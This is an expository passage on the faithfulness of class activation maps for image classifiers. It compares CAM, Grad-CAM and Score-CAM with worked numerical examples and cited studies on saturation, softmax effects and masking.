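# Faithfulness of gradient-free class activation maps

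## What class activation maps show and what faithfulness means

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap of an image whose bright areas should mark the parts that led a neural network to a particular class. When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn as "dog", it may have relied on the dog or on the grass, since many photographs of dogs include lawns. Test accuracy won't reveal which it used if the dogs in the test photographs are also on lawns. Networks do learn such shortcuts. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognized boats by the water and trains by the rails, and the image models in *MiMu* (2025) relied strongly on backgrounds. For a single image, a CAM should show whether the network used the dog or the lawn by highlighting the one it used.

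That inference is only as good as the map's faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the network used for its output.

### From pixels to a class score

CAMs were first developed for convolutional neural networks. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the grid it receives. Each filter, or channel, detects a feature and produces its own grid, called an activation map, with large values where the feature appears. One channel may respond to fur and another to vertical edges, while many respond to patterns that have no name. A ReLU function usually follows, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

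Activation maps get coarser with depth. VGG-16, an old network still used a lot in the CAM literature, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layers produce maps of 14 × 14 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, so a heatmap made from these maps cannot resolve anything finer.

The layers between these activation maps and the class scores make up the head. In the simplest head, global average pooling replaces each activation map with its mean. For each class, a linear layer then multiplies each mean by a learned weight specific to that channel and class, and adds up the results. The sum is the class's logit, or raw score. Softmax turns the logits into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The derivative of a logit with respect to one cell of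 an activation map is the rate at which the logit changes when the value in that cell changes slightly, and the gradient is the collection of all these derivatives.

### One formula, different weights

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM-style methods and give the form that most of them share:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

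Here $A^k$ is the activation map of channel $k$, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the channel weight, a single number that multiplies the whole map for class $c$. The ReLU sets to zero the cells where the evidence, on balance, counts against the class. Software then rescales the result to the range 0 to 1, enlarges it to the image's size and shows it in color. The methods differ mostly in their channel weights.

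Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM and read the weights directly off the final linear layer. This requires the simple head, and with that head it is exact. If each activation map has $Z$ cells and $w_k^c$ is the learned weight, the logit is

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

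Zhou and colleagues set the constant bias term to zero. The inner sum on the right is the CAM before the ReLU, which they did not apply. The logit is therefore the average of this map, and each cell contributes a share.

Two channels and a 2 × 2 grid are enough to see this. Suppose that channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to grass, and that the dog is in the upper part of the picture:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

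With weights of 2 and −1 for the class "dog", the weighted sum, the ReLU and the rescaling give

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\-2&-4\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0.25\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The means of the two activation maps are 1.5 and 2, so the logit is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1, which is also the mean of the combined map's values, 8, 2, −2 and −4. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the mean to 2.5. The displayed map's mean no longer equals the logit because the map leaves out the evidence against "dog".

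Another network, which has learned to treat grass as a sign of dogs, has weights of 0.5 and 2. With the same activation maps, its class activation map has values of 2 and 5 in the upper row and 4 and 8 in the lower, and the logit is 4.75. The peak is now on the grass, so the two networks' class activation maps differ even though both networks could label the photograph "dog".

CAM requires a specific classification head. To use it on networks such as AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with pooling and fine-tune on 1.3 million images. These changes lowered classification performance by 1–2% in most cases. The resulting CAM explains the modified network rather than the original one that people wanted to understand.

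Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery. Their channel weight is the spatial average of the gradient of the class score, where $y^c$ is the logit:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The head can now be any differentiable function. With the simple head, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that the derivative in every cell is then $w_k^c/Z$, and the constant factor disappears in the rescaling. In the first example above, the derivatives are 0.5 and −0.25, a quarter of the weights, and the final map is identical. With other heads, the derivative can differ from cell to cell, and one average per channel may not reflect what the network computed.

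Rescaling also hides how highly the network ranked the class, because the brightest cell always gets the value 1. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat, in ways a person couldn't see, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. They reasonably count this as robustness, but it also means that a bright map for "boxer" doesn't show that the network predicted a boxer.

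Gradient-free methods keep the weighted sum but set the channel weights without differentiating the score, usually by running the network again on altered inputs or activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed the best-known method, *Score-CAM*, partly to avoid gradient saturation, in which a feature matters to the score but the score's derivative with respect to it is near zero.

### Faithful, plausible, well localized

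Selvaraju and colleagues define the faithfulness of a visualization as its ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) has a stricter definition that suits heatmaps better, which is that an explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

Neither definition depends on whether the map looks right, because a map that looks wrong can still show what the classifier used. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag, a kind of watermark. One classifier was an older type of model built on Fisher vectors, and its heatmap for a horse photograph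 was brightest in the lower left corner, on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the score for "horse" fell significantly. When they pasted it into a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The other classifier was a neural network. Its heatmap lay on the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its output virtually unchanged. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a different technique from CAM, but the same reasoning applies.

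So both heatmaps correctly showed what their own classifiers relied on. Someone who didn't know about the tag could easily think the Fisher vector map was bad because it doesn't highlight the horse. A method that highlighted the horse instead would have produced a more convincing map, but it would have misrepresented what the classifier used.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is, and insist on separating it from faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, and comparisons with human-made labels tend to as well. This weakens a fair amount of the evidence for faithfulness in CAM papers. Wang and colleagues,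 for instance, begin their experiments with a visual comparison and praise their maps for being smoother and less noisy than others. This supports the maps' plausibility, but the case for their faithfulness has to rest on the paper's other tests.

Localization is a separate property, the overlap between the bright area of the map and a region that a person has marked, such as a box around the dog. It is popular partly because it is easy to score. As Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, annotators can mark where a target is. They cannot mark what the model relied on in the same way, because that is hidden inside the model and may lie partly or wholly outside the marked region. If a network actually uses the lawn, a map that covers the dog instead is well localized but unfaithful.

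Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, put numbers on the gap. They trained a network to tell three types of brain tumor apart on 3,064 MRI slices, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the brightest pixel fell inside the tumor in 36% of images, up from 27%. The faithfulness scores went in different directions:

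| Test | Ordinary training | Extra objective | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore pixels, brightest first | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Remove pixels, brightest first | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Remove whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Differences of 0.05 mean little with one dataset and one random seed, but localization clearly improved and faithfulness did not. The result for pituitary tumors is stranger, because accuracy stayed above 94% with both networks although the brightest pixel fell on the tumor in fewer than 13% of images. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may use something other than the tumor, and a localization score cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second is plausible because earlier work had predicted tumor type in this dataset from non-tumor information.

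No one should expect a map to be perfectly faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model redundant, and concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that an explanation, being an approximation, must lose information, but they conclude, more mildly, that researchers should stop refuting methods by single counterexamples and measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This approach seems more useful for CAMs, since people mostly apply them to networks that already exist. It also means that one cannot simply accept or reject the claim that "Score-CAM is faithful".

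### Where the evidence lay and how the network used it

A heatmap holds one number per location, so it can show where the evidence lay but not how the network reasoned from it. Rudin illustrates this with two attention maps for the same picture of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give a subtler example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. A network classified a bird as a Northern Flicker, and the heatmap is brightest on the bird's head, above all on the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the color of these features, their shape, or both were decisive.

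A CAM loses the information when it sums over channels. In the network above that relies on grass, the upper right cell has the value 5, of which 1 came from fur and 4 from grass, but the map shows only the 5. The map also loses combinations of regions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmap explanations assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. This is true of the cells of the last activation maps under the simple head, where the logit is a plain sum over them. It is false for a head that responds to an ear only when there is also a snout, and coloring the two regions cannot show that dependence.

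Watermarks can also make a faithful map misleading. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random Chinese characters to 998 ImageNet photographs and tested 20 well-known networks, most of them convolutional. Nearly all had classes whose logits separated the marked images from the clean ones; GoogLeNet had 285 such classes out of 1,000. The best-known case is "carton", a class with many watermarked training images. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that the PyTorch version of VGG-16, the network Wang and colleagues used for most of their Score-CAM experiments, uses the watermark to predict "carton". These watermarks are generally in the center of the image, where the carton is also likely to be. A map that is bright in the center could therefore be faithful, plausible and well localized, yet still lead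 an observer to believe wrongly that the network had recognized a box.

Some evidence has no location in the image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to rely only on a watermark, predicting "zebra" when it was present and "horse" when it was absent. A faithful map highlights the watermark when it is present, but has no region to highlight for "horse" because that prediction depends on the watermark's absence.

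People use other information to get from where a map is bright to how the network classifies the image. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. The Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hair, which alone is compatible with many explanations, such as the network detecting surgical caps. The evidence for a gender stereotype came from the errors, in which female doctors were labeled as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and from a count of the training images, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

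## Why gradients can misstate a channel's importance

Wang and colleagues designed Score-CAM because they had two objections to Grad-CAM's channel weights. The first is gradient saturation. They argue that the gradients used to compute the weights tend to vanish, because a sigmoid flattens out at its ends and a ReLU is flat for negative inputs. An important feature could then get a weight near zero.

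Wang et al., who proposed Score-CAM, call the second problem "false confidence", meaning that Grad-CAM may give one channel a higher weight than another even though it contributes less to the class score. To show this, they picked activation maps at random, enlarged each one to the size of the image and used it as a mask, so that only the region where the channel was active stayed visible. They measured how much each masked image raised the class score above a baseline. In their example, three channels had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight was active on the head, and its masked image raised the score the least.

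This is one example with three channels. Wang and colleagues write that such cases are easy to find, but they did not count them, so the example gives no error rate. They say the cause may be both vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients.

Later papers are less tentative. *CF-CAM* (2025) calls both problems "critical flaws" of gradient-based methods and groups similar channels so that those with usable gradients can make up for saturated ones. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) attributes maps that cover only part of an object to saturation. Partial coverage is weak evidence of saturation, though, since the network may have used only part of the object. Whether saturation occurs depends on the score being differentiated, the layers in the head and the layer whose activation maps are being explained, although both papers describe it as a general weakness of gradient-based maps.

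### The softmax factor

Saturation is easiest to see in the softmax. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on how far its logit $z_1$ is ahead of the other logit $z_2$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}},\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_1}=p(1-p)$$

| Probability $p$ | Lead $z_1-z_2$ | Derivative $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.00009999 |

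The derivative is about 2,500 times smaller at a probability of 0.9999 than at 0.5. This seems to be the problem that Wang and colleagues describe, and their paper defines Grad-CAM with the derivative of the class probability. But Selvaraju and colleagues originally defined it with the logit, the score before the softmax, so the original method has no factor of $p(1-p)$. Both versions are in use. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) report finding implementations of Grad-CAM that differentiate the probability.

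Even there, the small factor does little harm. By the chain rule, the derivative of the probability with respect to one cell of an activation map is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_{ij}^k}=p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial A_{ij}^k}-\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

The factor in front is the same for every cell and channel, so it shrinks the whole map evenly, and rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 undoes this. Using $\log p$ instead of $p$ as the score also introduces only a common factor, because the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times the derivative of $p$. In Lerma and Lucas's VGG-19 example, the Grad-CAM maps from the two scores were accordingly almost indistinguishable. The choice of score did make a visible difference for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the original. Each image has its own probability,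 so the factor differs between images and changes how much each one counts.

The factor $1-p$ can also be so small that the computer treats it as zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows an image that a ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Rounding is a more likely cause than the vanishing gradient, which is Cai's explanation, because rescaling should cancel a tiny common factor. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores this probability as exactly 1 and gets exactly 0 for $1-p$. Rescaling can't recover values that have been multiplied by zero.

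### Logits or probabilities

Once the common factor is gone, the two scores still give different maps, because a probability depends on the other classes too. Write $E_c$ for the Grad-CAM map of class $c$ computed from its logit, before the final ReLU. Cai proves that the map computed from the probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

The proof takes two steps. The derivative of $p_c$ is $p_c(1-p_c)$ with respect to the class's own logit and $-p_cp_k$ with respect to the logit of another class $k$. Averaging gradients and multiplying them by activation maps are both linear operations, so the same sum carries over from the derivatives to the maps. The other classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_c$, which means that one can also write

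$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c(1-p_c)\Big(E_c-\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}E_k\Big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the class's map minus a weighted average of the other classes' maps. The average's weights don't shrink as the network gets more confident. If "dog" has a probability of 0.9999 and "cat" has 0.00009, "cat" still gets 90% of the weight.

The two activation maps from the previous section, with fur in the upper part of the picture and grass mostly in the lower, show how much this can change. Suppose that fur has a weight of 2 for both "dog" and "cat", while grass has a weight of 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The logits are 5 and 1, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. Leaving out constant factors, the maps for "dog" are

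$$E_{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&6\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_{\text{dog}}-E_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit map peaks on the fur and the probability map peaks on the grass. Both are correct. The fur raised the score for "dog" the most, but it raised the score for "cat" by the same amount, so only the grass made "dog" more probable than "cat".

Something similar happens with real photographs. In a picture of a boxer and a cat, Cai found that ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, and that the probability map did not. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, had already proposed explaining a class by this kind of contrast, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on bird photographs and selected images for which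 the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species they kept the areas that its map marked as positive, blurred the rest and measured the probability of that species relative to its rival:

| Species explained | Unaltered image | Areas from the logit map | Areas from the probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Second most probable | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

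The probability maps did much better, but the test measures the contrast between two classes, which is what these maps describe, so it can't show that the logit maps were wrong about the logit. In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used nine networks and changed the pixels of images slightly in the direction of a gradient. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit, while following the contrast with other classes raised the probability and the accuracy.

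Lerma and Lucas have a more basic objection to logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the image, it changes the gradient of each logit. In the example above, subtracting the mean of the grass map from both logits would give grass a weight of 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat". The classifier's probabilities would stay the same for every image, but its logit map for "dog" would lie entirely on the fur. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same observation about gradients with respect to pixels and concludes that individual logits and their gradients "are meaningless on their own".

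The softmax training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't determine the part they share. But the subtraction in the example is artificial and doesn't show that the shared part is large in networks that people actually train.

Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, partly because the gradient of the training loss is the gradient of the correct class's probability times $-1/p$, whereas a single logit's gradient leaves out the other classes. They make an exception for Grad-CAM, suggesting logits because the probability's gradient can vanish. For methods that add up gradients along a path of images, they suggest probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found instead that CAM methods tended to do better with probabilities and path methods with logits. The exception for Grad-CAM seems unnecessary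 unless the network is extremely confident, since the rescaling removes the vanishing factor. Differentiating the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, avoids the factor altogether and gives the expression in the large brackets above.

### Hidden layers in the head

Softmax shrinks the gradients of all channels alike, but a hidden layer in the head can block the gradients of some channels and leave others untouched, and rescaling cannot correct that. In VGG-16, the last activation maps pass through max pooling and two hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units each before the final linear layer. A ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged if its input is positive and blocks it if the input is negative, so the gradient reflects only the paths through the head on which every unit is active.

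An active ReLU never levels off, so it takes at least one inactive unit to flatten the response to a feature that is strongly present. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small network that does this. In formulas, it amounts to

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2),\qquad y=1-h$$

Let $x_1$ be an ear channel and $x_2$ a snout channel. When both are 0, the score $y$ is 0. When both are 1, the score is 1 and the hidden unit $h$ is off, so small changes in either channel have no effect and both derivatives are zero. If a grass channel is also at 1 and contributes 0.1 to the score, the three channel weights are 0, 0 and 0.1, even though the ear and snout account for 1 of the total 1.1. The map shows only the grass, and the rescaling displays it at full brightness. Removing the ear alone wouldn't change the score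 either, so methods without gradients can make the same mistake.

Gradients can also overstate a channel's importance. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU unit that outputs only the part of its input above 10. At an input of 10.1, its output is 0.1 and its derivative is 1. A gradient-based CAM multiplies the derivative by the activation, so it credits the channel with 10.1, about a hundred times its effect on the output. This kind of error would look like false confidence, even though nothing has saturated.

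Max pooling adds a smaller distortion. It keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 window, so at most 49 of the 196 cells in a 14 × 14 VGG-16 map have a nonzero derivative. A cell just below the maximum in its window has a derivative of zero, even though it would become the maximum if the larger value fell enough. Since this happens in every channel, it may not change the channels' relative weights much.

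The saturation criticism is therefore valid in principle for VGG-16. Draelos and Carin likewise offer no guarantee for heads with several fully connected layers, either for Grad-CAM or for their own gradient-based method. How often saturation distorts the weights in such a head has to be measured, and the three channels in Wang and colleagues' example are not enough to establish it.

### Average pooling and one linear layer

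Many later networks have the simple head, in which global average pooling feeds directly into one linear layer. With this head, the logit's gradient cannot saturate at the last activation maps. A small change to one of the $Z$ cells of activation map $k$ changes the map's mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the logit changes by $w_k^c$ times the change in the mean. The derivative is therefore $w_k^c/Z$, the constant that makes Grad-CAM and CAM identical. It doesn't depend on the activations, so it is the same for every image, however strongly the feature is present.

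The logit is a linear function of the activation maps, so the derivative also correctly predicts the effect of large changes. Setting all of map $k$ to zero lowers the logit by exactly $w_k^c$ times the map's mean. Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this type. They also consider heads with one linear layer and no pooling, where the derivative in each cell is again constant and nothing saturates.

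In a ResNet, the proof holds for the maps after the final ReLU. After its last convolution, the network normalizes the output, adds the block's input and applies this ReLU before pooling. If the maps are taken directly from the last convolution instead, the head includes the ReLU, which blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative.

The simple head also shows the flaw in the argument for false confidence. Suppose two channels have weights of 3 and 2, and their activation maps have means of 0.5 and 2. They contribute 1.5 and 4 to the logit, so the channel with the higher weight contributes less, even though both derivatives are exactly right. Wang and colleagues reason that a higher weight in Grad-CAM implies that the channel's region is at least as important. But the brightness of the map is the weight times the activation, so a weakly active channel with a high weight can still be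 faint.

Their test also measures effects other than the channel's own contribution. They stretch every activation map to the range 0 to 1 before using it as a mask, which removes the difference between strongly and weakly active channels. Passing the masked image through all the convolutional layers again also changes the other channels. Their example is therefore compatible with correct gradients, with saturation and with the threshold error described above. A fairer check of the gradient would remove one activation map, leave the others unchanged, and compare the change in the logit with that channel's weight times its mean activation.

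### Saturation before the explained layer

Grad-CAM differentiates only the head, while much of the evidence for saturation concerns derivatives with respect to pixels, which pass through the whole network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to normal intensity. GoogLeNet's probability for the top class leveled off in every case, and for most images at about a fifth of normal intensity. The logits and the intermediate layers leveled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

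GoogLeNet has the simple head, so its logit can level off only if the weighted sum of its last activation maps does. The saturation must therefore have arisen in the convolutional layers that produce those maps. Grad-CAM does not differentiate through those layers, so this saturation does not affect its weights.

Gradients can misstate a pixel's importance. For a photograph that GoogLeNet classified as a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of those areas, the probability of that class rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. To address the problem, they proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up the pixel gradients along the path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the original.

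Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, examined what the flat part of that path contributes. For three networks and 2,500 ImageNet images, they split the path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise. They compared the attributions (the values the method assigns to pixels) from the steep part before the split with those from the flat part after it. To score faithfulness, they removed pixels in order of rank, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves, with a larger area indicating more faithful attributions.

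| Network | Position of the split (0 = baseline, 1 = image) | Size of flat-part attributions relative to steep part | Faithfulness, steep part | Faithfulness, flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

These gradients stayed well above zero where the logit hardly moved, so "vanishing" describes them poorly. Together they even outweighed the gradients from the steep part. This is possible because the attributions have to add up to the change in the logit, and large positive and negative values can cancel. Attributions from the flat part were also noisier and less faithful, so saturated pixel gradients may mislead when they are large and erratic as well as when they are small. Miglani and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM and left the effects on other gradient-based methods to future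 work.

Their findings are relevant to Grad-CAM when it is used on an earlier layer. The head then includes every convolutional layer and ReLU after the chosen activation maps, so even a ResNet's head is no longer linear. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localizes objects less well at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. They attribute this to the features, which respond to smaller patches of the image and carry less meaning, so the result is not evidence of saturation by itself.

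The saturation criticism doesn't apply to the logit when a ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet is explained at its last activation maps. For the probability, it applies there only when confidence is so extreme that rounding destroys the gradient. It can hold for either score in VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose heads have hidden ReLU layers, and at earlier layers in any of these networks. Wang and colleagues worked mostly with VGG-16, so their results don't necessarily carry over to a ResNet, where Grad-CAM's weights for the logit are already exact.

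## How Score-CAM weights channels by masking the image

Score-CAM sets its channel weights with the same masking test Wang and colleagues used to argue that Grad-CAM shows false confidence. The test measures the effect of a large change to the image, so the weights don't depend on the score's gradient at the original image.

### The algorithm step by step

For an image $X$ and a class $c$, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

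1. Run the network on the image and keep the activation maps $A^k$ of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16 there are 512 of them.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a value for how active the channel was there.
3. Rescale each enlarged map to the range 0 to 1, which turns it into a mask $H^k$.
4. Multiply the image by each mask, pixel by pixel, to keep only the region where the channel was active.
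5. Run the network on each masked image and record the class score. With 512 channels, this takes 512 further runs.
6. Subtract the class score of a baseline image $X_b$. The result is the confidence gain $g_k$.
7. Apply a softmax across the channels to turn the gains into channel weights.
8. Multiply each activation map by its weight, add up the maps and apply a ReLU, which should remove the evidence against the class.

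In formulas, with $U$ for the enlargement, $\circ$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $f_c$ for the class score, this is

$$H^k=\frac{U(A^k)-\min U(A^k)}{\max U(A^k)-\min U(A^k)},\qquad g_k=f_c(X\circ H^k)-f_c(X_b)$$

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, 0 blanks it, and values in between fade it. Wang and colleagues prefer these soft masks to binary masks because a channel marks a region rather than single pixels.

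A blanked pixel is gray rather than black. The usual preprocessing subtracts the average color of ImageNet photographs from every pixel, so zero stands for that average. Wang and colleagues use an all-zero image as their baseline, the same image a mask of zeros would produce. The confidence gain is therefore how much revealing the channel's region raises the score of a blank gray image. A blurred baseline would fit the formula less well, because multiplying by the mask would still fade pixels to gray instead of to the blurred image.

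The last step adds up the original activation maps instead of the masks. This preserves the differences in strength between maps, which rescaling removes by giving faint and strong maps the same range.

Score-CAM, like most CAM methods, gives each activation map a single weight. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, object that later layers may use different parts of the same map differently. For instance, if a fur channel is active on both a dog and a sheepskin rug, its mask reveals both. The rug then gets the same weight as the dog, even if only the dog raises the score.

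### Random masks in RISE

Explaining a network by masking its input is older than Score-CAM. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, draws many small random masks $M_i$, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up, weighted by the class score of each masked image:

$$L^c_{\text{RISE}}\propto\sum_i f_c(X\circ M_i)\,M_i$$

A pixel is bright if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible. RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs, while Score-CAM also needs access to an internal layer. Each channel in that layer provides a mask that already follows the content of the image, so Score-CAM doesn't have to generate masks, and its result doesn't vary from run to run.

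Using activation maps as masks also limits what Score-CAM can highlight. With positive weights, a region stays dark if no channel of the chosen layer was active there, even if blanking that region would change the score. RISE can highlight any region, but its maps contain noise from the random sampling. Score-CAM's maps look smoother, as expected from a weighted sum of a few hundred enlarged 14 × 14 maps.

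RISE and Score-CAM also differ in which other parts of the image are visible when they test a region. A random mask usually reveals several unrelated parts of the image, so over many masks RISE tests each part together with many others. Score-CAM tests each channel's region once, with the rest of the image faded or blank.

### Softmax across channels

Wang and colleagues' formal definition of Score-CAM omits the softmax (step 7) and uses the confidence gain itself as the channel weight. The softmax appears only in their pseudocode, with a comment that the weights should add up to 1. Dividing all the weights by the same number to achieve this doesn't affect the displayed heatmap, because software rescales the map afterwards. But the softmax also exponentiates the gains, which does change the map.

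One consequence is that the baseline no longer matters. Write $S_k$ for the score of masked image $k$ and $b$ for the baseline's score. Then

$$\frac{e^{S_k-b}}{\sum_j e^{S_j-b}}=\frac{e^{-b}\,e^{S_k}}{e^{-b}\sum_j e^{S_j}}=\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The baseline's score is the same for every channel, so it cancels and step 6 has no effect. Black, gray and blurred baselines all give the same weights.

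Without the softmax, the choice of baseline would matter a lot. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh describe the weight as the normalized change in the logit from the original, unmasked image. Suppose that the original image has a logit of 8, the blank image has 0 and three masked images have 6, 4 and 1. The changes for the masked images are 6, 4 and 1 relative to the blank image, but −2, −4 and −7 relative to the original. If one used these negative numbers directly as weights, the ReLU would set the entire map to zero.

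The softmax also makes every weight positive, since exponentials are always positive. No channel can then count against the class. Take the two activation maps from the first section, with fur in the upper part of the picture and grass mostly in the lower. Suppose that revealing the fur raises the logit for "dog" by 3 compared with the baseline, while revealing the grass lowers it by 1. The weighted sums without and with the softmax are

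$$3A^1-A^2=\begin{pmatrix}12&4\\-2&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0.98A^1+0.02A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3.93&2.00\\0.04&0.07\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU sets the two grass cells to zero on the left but changes nothing on the right, where the grass remains as faint support for "dog". The ReLU on the right has no effect for any layer whose activation maps come after a ReLU, because those maps contain no negative numbers. The error is tiny here because the two logits are far apart. It grows as they get closer, and hundreds of small errors can add up.

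### Logits or probabilities

The spread of the scores depends on whether they are logits or probabilities, and the Score-CAM paper is unclear about this. Its notation defines the network's output as a probability, but the score is labeled a logit in a pseudocode comment. The paper also recommends "post-softmax" values when discussing normalization, but does not specify whether the softmax is over classes or across channels.

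Suppose that three masked images have logits of 6, 4 and 1 for "dog" and probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05. For simplicity, let the baseline score 0 on both scales. Depending on how one reads the paper, the channels' shares of the total weight are:

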